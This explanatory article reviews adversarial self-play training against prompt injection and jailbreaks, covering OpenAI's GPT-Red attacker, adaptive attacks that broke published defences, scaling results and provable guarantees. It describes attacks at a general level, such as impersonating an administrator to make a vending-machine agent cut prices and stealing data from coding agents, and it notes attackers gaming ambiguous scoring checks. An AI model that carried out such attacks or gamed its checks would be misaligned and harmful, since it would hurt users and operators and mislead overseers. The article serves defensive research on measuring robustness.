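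3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees how the defender responds, revises the draft, and submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time. The system discards the trial runs.
4. The system checks that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack at the chosen place, and the defender resumes its task from there.
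6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Trial queries in step 3 make an attacker stronger without changing its weights. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested an attacker with its weights fixed and compared two ways of using the same number of queries. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise one attack based on the defender's responses than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many attack variants at once.

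The check in step 4 keeps GPT-Red from cheating by changing things a real attacker couldn't. A real attacker might control part of a web page but not the search tool that fetched it, so GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a few unprotected files. Programs and language models enforce these limits.

The separate rewards in step 6 keep the defender from achieving safety by abandoning any task that looks suspicious. OpenAI adapted most of the environments from tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary skills, so the defender practises resisting attacks and being useful on the same tasks. These tasks cover web browsing, email and calendars, general function calls and programming. Some attacks are images, such as a doctored receipt.

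For direct injections, a program can often decide who won, for example by checking whether the defender revealed a secret number. But the attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules. In one case, the instructions banned certain symbols, and an attacker got the checking program to record a violation by asking for a reply in Chinese. Such losses aren't real failures of the defender, so some of the measured attack success is noise.

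Jailbreak attempts need a judge, so the system scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. It rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to translate or reword it, since the answer would give the user no new information. It also rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

### Why one defender was not enough

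In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. A style that works keeps earning rewards across tasks, so training does little to push the attacker toward other styles. A defender that learns should eventually force the attacker to change styles. Attacks in Self-RedTeam did stay fairly varied against one learning defender, but in OpenAI's experiments the pressure from the defender was often too weak.

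Training an attacker against several defenders with different strengths rewards it for using its trial queries to find its current opponent's weaknesses. If one defender is good at spotting impersonation and another at spotting fake error messages, no single style of attack beats both. Wallace and colleagues found it especially useful to include defenders that were highly robust to different kinds of attack.

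To check that the attacker was adapting, the researchers trained an early version of it against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which is consistent with adaptation. However, an attack selected because it beat one model will tend to do somewhat worse on any other, even if the attacker did not adapt.

When only the attacker was trained, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on, and it was more likely to repeat one strategy.

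### Progress during self-play

The attacker's success rate rose and fell during training. Such swings could mean either progress or a cycle, but two further tests favor progress.

One test pitted saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender, including the old ones. The other test measured the defenders' robustness to attacks held out of training, which rose fairly steadily. Both tests used direct injections, and the second used a smaller defender than OpenAI's main models. Neither test included a new attacker trained against the finished defender.

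The researchers also tested whether the attacker's learning helped the defender. One defender trained against a frozen language model instructed to attack, another against a frozen model that could also make trial queries, and a third in self-play. The self-play defender improved fastest and became the most robust.

A learning attacker helped more here than in AdvGame, where the defender kept most of its improvement without one. Scale may be one reason, since a frozen attacker gives a defender less and less to learn from as training goes on. But the test may also have favored the self-play defender. OpenAI's direct-injection benchmarks consist largely of attacks that trained attackers found in other runs, and practice against a trained attacker should help a defender resist those. The ranking may well hold on a more neutral test, but the gap could shrink.

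### GPT-Red against human attackers

In the 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge, a public competition, people attacked AI agents in a range of tasks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues later described the competition and the attacks people wrote for it. OpenAI rebuilt the challenge internally, removed the human attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1 for the same scenarios, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

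Training accounts for only part of that lead. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack, and did much better once it could make trial queries. GPT-Red, which had both the queries and the training, did best. The scenarios were also supplied ready-made, which favors a model. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

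The researchers also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation and then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

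In a further test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a programming agent in ten new scenarios. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Each attacker had three runs, so this is reasonably good evidence that GPT-Red learned more in training than how to beat its training tasks.

### From GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6

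OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, then had it generate prompt injections and included them in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 took no part in the self-play run, and GPT-Red's weights did not change in response to anything GPT-5.6 learned. For GPT-5.6, the procedure was therefore closer to Gemini's single pass than to a contest, although the attacker was far more capable.

The researchers sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each type of task and the entire domain of programming agents. The table lists the main results.

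| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and programming tasks | GPT-Red | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| New attacks in the 2025 challenge scenarios | GPT-Red, with trial queries | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original attacks from the 2025 challenge | People | None succeeded |
| Text imitating the defender's own reasoning | An attacker that specialized in this | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
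| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |

The figures differ so much partly because the tests select attacks differently. The first row includes attacks chosen for their strength, while the second averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts. A small group of attacks can usually work even when the average is low.

The under-4% figure also can't be compared with the 84% that GPT-Red achieved on GPT-5.1, even though both come from the same scenarios, because the 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, while the under-4% figure is the share of attempts that succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rates as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with 20 tries would have a 54% chance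 of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI found that these results came with no loss of general ability, and it checked that the model wasn't achieving them by refusing legitimate requests.

### What the GPT-5.6 results leave open

GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and carried out most of the tests. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tends to write, and a different attacker might write other kinds. Trial queries partly address this problem because they let GPT-Red adjust each attack to GPT-5.6's responses. But GPT-Red's weights were fixed before GPT-5.6 was finished. Continuing GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. In Go, an attacker that won no games against a repaired KataGo won 47% after further training.

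OpenAI's plans support this reading. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to give the next attacker a better learning signal, and they call this cycle a flywheel for safety. If they are right, training against GPT-5.6 should produce a stronger attacker than the one used to test that model.

The paper's strongest evidence of generalization comes from the held-out domains. GPT-5.6 had not trained against GPT-Red's attacks on programming agents, yet it became more robust to them too, so it must have learned something more general than how to handle particular tasks. This is good evidence that the robustness extends to new tasks, but much weaker evidence that it extends to new attackers, because GPT-Red also wrote the attacks on the held-out tasks.

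The human attacks come from outside the loop, and GPT-5.6 resisted every one. But people wrote them in 2025 against older models, so they could not adapt them to GPT-5.6's defences. This can matter a lot. In the Gemini experiment, old attacks worked 18% of the time on the new model, but TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time once it could search for an attack on that model directly. GPT-5.6's perfect score on replayed attacks shows that OpenAI has closed known weaknesses, but people who attacked GPT-5.6 itself might find others.

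The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is the most striking result and the hardest to attribute to a single cause. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart and differ in many ways besides this training. OpenAI had also been using attacks from weaker precursors of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of several rounds of work. Comparing GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks would have better isolated their effect.

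Still, general progress alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. Shi and colleagues found that more capable versions of Gemini weren't reliably harder to attack. In a closer comparison, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often on the hardest direct-injection benchmark as the best production model from four months earlier. Training on the attacks probably caused most of the improvement against this one class of attack, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

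The evidence also covers only part of robustness, since almost all the results above concern prompt injections delivered as text. GPT-Red had less training on image attacks, attacks spread over several conversation turns, and jailbreaks.

### Later models and other laboratories

OpenAI continued this training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that average robustness to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and that robustness to direct injections reached 99.99%. These tests again relied on GPT-Red, so the same doubt applies. More training against an attacker should improve a model's score against that attacker, even if the model becomes no more resistant to others.

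The card's jailbreak tests are better designed in this respect and also fill a gap in the earlier work. In the fixed tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. In other tests, held-out attackers could adjust their strategy over several turns, and the defender succeeded only if it gave no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models under both conditions. OpenAI describes the held-out attackers as quite different from those used in training. This is the strongest evidence so far that the company's robustness training carries over to new attackers, although it covers only jailbreaks and the attackers were OpenAI's own.

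Results were mixed for the two smaller GPT-6 models. 鲍 (Bao), in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on their system card, gives robustness to indirect injections as 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. Sol's failure rate was therefore 2.87%, down from its predecessor's 3.77%, while Luna's was 4.20%, up from 2.94%. If OpenAI used the same test for both generations, the newer Luna was easier to attack than the older one, but a harder test could also explain the rise.

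ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a secondhand summary from a German IT consultancy, gives a less favorable account of Astra. It reports that the model failed 8.5% of indirect injection test scenarios, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These figures warrant some caution, but they don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. If each attack attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, about 42 independent attempts would produce at least one success 8.5% of the time.

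Real attack attempts aren't independent of one another. A SuperAlign blog post reports Anthropic's own prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach that level. Attacks evidently failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others, so the average success rate per attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do.

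The setting mattered even more than the number of attempts. With safeguards on, 200 attempts on the same kind of agent still succeeded 57.1% of the time. But when Claude Opus 4.6 worked on programming tasks with a limited set of tools, none of 200 attempts succeeded, with or without the safeguards.

Anthropic and Google also train their models to resist attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of reinforcement learning on hostile inputs. In this kind of training, the inputs can come from human testers, language models instructed to attack, or real attacks on deployed products. At Google DeepMind, Shi and colleagues continuously run automated attacks against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini. They consider adversarial training necessary but insufficient, and recommend building the surrounding system on the assumption that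 someone will eventually manipulate the model.

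## What tests of the trained defender can prove

Tests of a trained defender range from a rematch with its last opponent to a mathematical proof. The table lists the main tests in rough order of strength, with the most a developer can conclude if the defender passes each one.

| Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| The last training opponent | The defender has learned to cope with that opponent |
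| All saved past opponents | It has also kept what it learned in earlier rounds |
| Attackers from separate training runs | Its robustness extends beyond the attackers it trained with |
| A fresh attacker with a stated budget | One search method, with that much computation, found no reliable attack on this defender |
| Skilled people | Those people, with the time and access they had, found none either |
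| A mathematical guarantee | No attack in the covered set works, if the assumptions hold |

A cross-play matrix covers the second test. The Go defender from the nine-round contest did well on it when it had enough search, but it still lost to new attackers. The tests of GPT-5.6 on held-out tasks are harder to classify because OpenAI changed the tasks but kept the same attacker.

### Why a failed attack proves little

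Let *L*(*a*) be the share of matches that a defender loses to attacker *a*. Its worst-case loss rate is the maximum over every possible attacker, so for any particular attacker *â*

$$L^{*}=\max_{a} L(a)\;\ge\; L(\hat a)$$

If *â* wins 90% of its matches, the defender's worst-case loss rate is at least 90%. If *â* wins none, we learn only that this rate is at least 0%, which is true of every defender. The search for a winning attacker may have failed because the defender is robust or because the search was weak.

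Lisý and Bowling (2016) applied this argument to poker in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. Their attacker looked only one action ahead, but it played by the rules, so it could not win more on average than the worst-case opponent. The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition had finished less than 0.024 big blinds per hand apart (a big blind is a compulsory bet, used here as a unit). The attacker won several big blinds per hand from the programs it played, including two of those three, which was more than they would have lost by folding every hand.

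The same attacker also missed a large weakness when the researchers restricted its actions. A player who always matches the opponent's bet, whatever the cards, loses about 50 big blinds per hand to a best response. The attacker won nothing against this player when it could only fold or match bets. It won 49 big blinds per hand when it could bet heavily in the last two rounds, but only 34 when it could do so in all four, because it tended to bet everything too early.

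Timbers and colleagues compared their learned attacker with this method on simple poker players whose true exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who always matches bets, the learned attacker found 69% of the true exploitability, while the older method found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker found 99% and the older method 65%. Neither method was better overall, so a tester should run several and report the result from the one that does the most damage.

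### What 300 games without a loss show

Suppose a defender plays 300 independent games against one attacker and loses none. If its true loss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If the defender plays about 300 games without a loss, the tester can rule out a loss rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce that record less than 5% of the time. For *n* games without a loss, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a loss rate above one in a million would take about three million games without a loss.

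Testing a defender against one attacker gives an upper limit on that attacker's win rate, but not on any other attacker's. The repaired KataGo played 50 games against the original cyclic attacker without losing, which implies that this attacker wins less than about 6% of the time. The retrained attacker won far more often.

The games must also be independent. Two programs that play without randomness will repeat the same game 300 times. In a language-model test, ten attempts on each of 30 requests count as only 30 trials, rather than 300, if every attempt on a given request ends the same way. The upper limit on the share of vulnerable requests is then nearly 10%.

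### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed collections of attacks or search methods that ignored how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computation. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences, and the team checked the attacks by hand to make sure they weren't just exploiting flaws in the scoring system.

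The success rate of attacks on two defences that add instructions or markings to the prompt rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Of four filters meant to detect attacks, three let more than 90% of attacks succeed and the fourth let 71% succeed.

The adversarially trained models did no better. StruQ failed in every case tested, and attacks on Circuit Breakers succeeded 100% of the time. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, up from 2% in its developers' tests. The table compares MetaSecAlign with the model it was built on and two commercial models, all three without added defences. An adaptive search could query the target up to 800 times per case, and the last column excludes cases where the search failed.

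| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign-70B, built on it | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that MetaSecAlign provides essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. The attacks' success rate supports that conclusion, but the search needed more than twice as many queries as against the original Llama, so the training seems to have made attacks somewhat harder to find. MetaSecAlign's developers had also trained it on tasks that didn't involve using tools, whereas the tasks in this test did. GPT-5 Mini shows most clearly that results against fixed attacks can mislead, since it scored perfectly against them but a search succeeded in three quarters of cases.

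These failures may not fully apply to contests between two models, because the three trained defences learned from attacks that fixed rules and optimization methods had produced. Nasr and colleagues point out that, for image classifiers, training gave meaningful robustness only when it included a search for new attacks as the classifier changed, and then only against the kinds of attack covered by the search. Contests include such a search, so they may well produce better defenders. But a min-max objective is evidently not enough by itself, since another of the 12 defences, a detector called Data Sentinel, had been trained with one and the researchers still bypassed it in every case.

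Automated search for attacks is also improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working on their own designed and tested attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods, including in attacks on MetaSecAlign.

The attacker's general ability matters as well as its budget. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models and found that jailbreak success depended on the capability gap between them. Attackers were highly effective when they were at least as capable as the target, and less effective when the target was more capable. A fresh attacker much weaker than the defender is therefore a poor test, however long it trains. A pass may also stop being good evidence of robustness once stronger attackers become available.

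### What the attack costs

A defender that somebody can eventually beat may still be useful if beating it takes too much effort. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how the effort required changes as both sides use more computation. The paper mostly tested classifiers, such as spam filters, because their mistakes are easy to identify. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights.

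Without safety training, larger models weren't reliably more robust than smaller ones. On a film-review task, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion weights. On the spam task, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

The researchers then ran adversarial training with a fixed attack procedure. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mix of the pool and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

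But success rose again when the attacker used more computation. Let *D* be the computation spent on adversarial training and *A* the computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. On the spam task, the results for each model size roughly follow

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s<1$$

Doubling *D* multiplies *A* by 2ˢ, which is less than 2. If *s* were 0.5, the defender would need four times as much training to double the attacker's work. These attackers may still do more work in total than the developer, because the developer trains the defender once, while they must repeat their work for every message they attack.

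Larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues. That is possible, but it extrapolates a long way from classifiers, and the defender does worse against an attack it hasn't trained on. Large models kept most of their robustness when the attacker moved its text from the end of the message to a point 90% of the way through, but no model reliably did when the text moved to the beginning.

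*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to chat models, comparing different jailbreaks by the computation they use. The table shows the average computation, in trillions of operations per request, that each attack had used by the time it succeeded on half of the requests. GCG and PAIR are the methods described earlier, and the last column is an attack that uses ready-made templates and needs little computation. "Not reached" means that GCG's success rate was still below 50% after ten steps.

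| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. The largest model has about 15 times as many weights, and GCG spends most of its computation running the target, so most of the 20-fold increase probably comes from running a bigger model and only a small part from better resistance. Because an attacker can choose the templates, the lowest figure in a row is a better measure of security than the highest.

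Safety training made Qwen3-4B somewhat harder to attack with PAIR and the templates but easier to attack with GCG, whose success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this rise to training on ordinary-language attacks, which GCG's strings don't resemble. A developer who tested only the kinds of attack used in training would have missed it.

The study didn't include attacks adapted to each defence, and the attacks it did include used little computing time. Even the slowest runs took about ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. The figures are useful for comparing these attacks, but they are weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do.

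### Skilled people

People can find attacks that automated search misses. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single run of the search. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than 69%.

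Surviving a human test therefore means more if many capable people took part, knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt. Such people may be getting harder to find. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a prompt-injection competition with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest in 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-guarded models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust. But attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson says fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A defender may therefore survive longer than its predecessors partly because fewer capable people attacked it.

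### Guarantees and what they cover

A mathematical guarantee can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, but only within a defined set. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, derive one by combining a model's results on many copies of a prompt, each with random parts removed. If a prompt has *n* tokens (words or parts of words), an attacker alters *k* of them, and each copy keeps *m*, the chance that a copy contains no altered token is

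$$\binom{n-k}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}$$

In a simplified version with *n* = 100 and *m* = 20, three altered tokens leave about 51% of the copies untouched. If all of those give a safe result, the attacker can't change the majority vote. Four altered tokens leave only 40% untouched, so there is no longer a guarantee. This kind of certificate covers every attack within its limit on altered tokens, but not one that rewrites the whole request.

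Other guarantees depend on how attacks behave. The guarantee for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, relies on the assumption that an attack always stops working once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the attack usually stops working, and derives a probability of safety from that. An attack written in ordinary language may survive many small changes, so a developer would have to check even the weaker assumption for each kind of attack.

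Some agents choose their actions before they read any untrusted text, so their design guarantees that the text can't change which actions they take. Nasr and colleagues left these agents out of their tests because most of the attacks would have been certain to fail. However, such agents can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what they read.

### A safety theorem for the equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an idealized version of their game. A judge gives the defender −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal and 0 or more for any other safe answer, and the attacker receives the negative of that score. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends.

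The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt *y*₀ unsafely. An attacker that always sends *y*₀ would hold it to −1.
2. At equilibrium, the attacker can't gain by switching to that strategy, so the defender's average reward must already be −1.
3. A defender that refuses everything earns 0. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

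The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, in which case the proof shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the attacker always sends the same harmful request, and the best response is a refusal, worth 0. On a harmless request that the attacker never sends, the defender gives a perfect answer worth +1 half the time and an unsafe answer worth −1 the other half. If the defender answers every other prompt safely, neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium even though half the defender's answers to the harmless request are unsafe.

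Self-RedTeam's actual match rewards happen to close this gap. A correct response earns the same maximum on every prompt, whether the prompt calls for an answer or a refusal, so a perfect defender always earns that maximum. If the defender averaged less on any prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt. So at an exact equilibrium of that game, every sampled response must be correct.

"Correct" still means correct according to the judge. If the judge labels a harmful answer safe, the defender can give that answer at equilibrium.

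The rewards for following the format and keeping a seed's label aren't part of the zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on each side's strategies and write that the theorem then applies unchanged. But the theorem needs some repair, because the limits exclude a defender that refuses harmless requests and an attacker that can send only harmful ones, and the proof may need both. One repair could be to have the attacker send *y*₀ only for seeds that share its label, and the defender refuse only harmful prompts. The guarantee would still cover only attackers that respect the limits, which real attackers need not do. Liu and colleagues' argument also leaves out the ordinary chat examples and the penalty for moving away from the original model, both of which affect what the defender learns.

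Training will at best come close to an equilibrium. Suppose neither side can gain more than ε by switching strategies. In the idealized game, the defender's average reward is then at least −ε, and an attacker that always sends the same prompt can lower it by at most another ε. Its average reward on any one prompt is therefore at least −2ε. If safe answers earn 0, an ε of 0.05 allows up to 10% of the answers to a prompt to be unsafe. If safe answers can earn more, the share can be higher.

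Nobody has measured ε for Self-RedTeam, because that would require finding each side's best response, which is the original search problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and they stopped training after 200 steps without testing for one. They note that late in training the defender's answers were judged harmless in nearly 100% of matches, but its opponent in those matches was the one it trained against. The finished defenders still failed on many of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, so they were evidently far from the theorem's equilibrium. Although the theorem is a good reason to design the game this way, it gives no assurance about any of these models.

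### What a robustness claim should report

- Who or what attacked the finished defender, what they knew about it, and whether any of them had taken part in its training.
- The budget for each attack, in computation, queries or hours of human work, and whether the success rate was still rising when the attack stopped.
- The number of independent cases, the number of attempts at each, and a confidence limit on the failure rate.
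- The result for the most successful attack and the cost of the cheapest one that worked, as well as the averages.
- The judge's error rates on a sample that people have checked.
- The share of harmless requests that the defender still handles properly.
- For a mathematical guarantee, the exact set of attacks it covers and the assumptions it needs.
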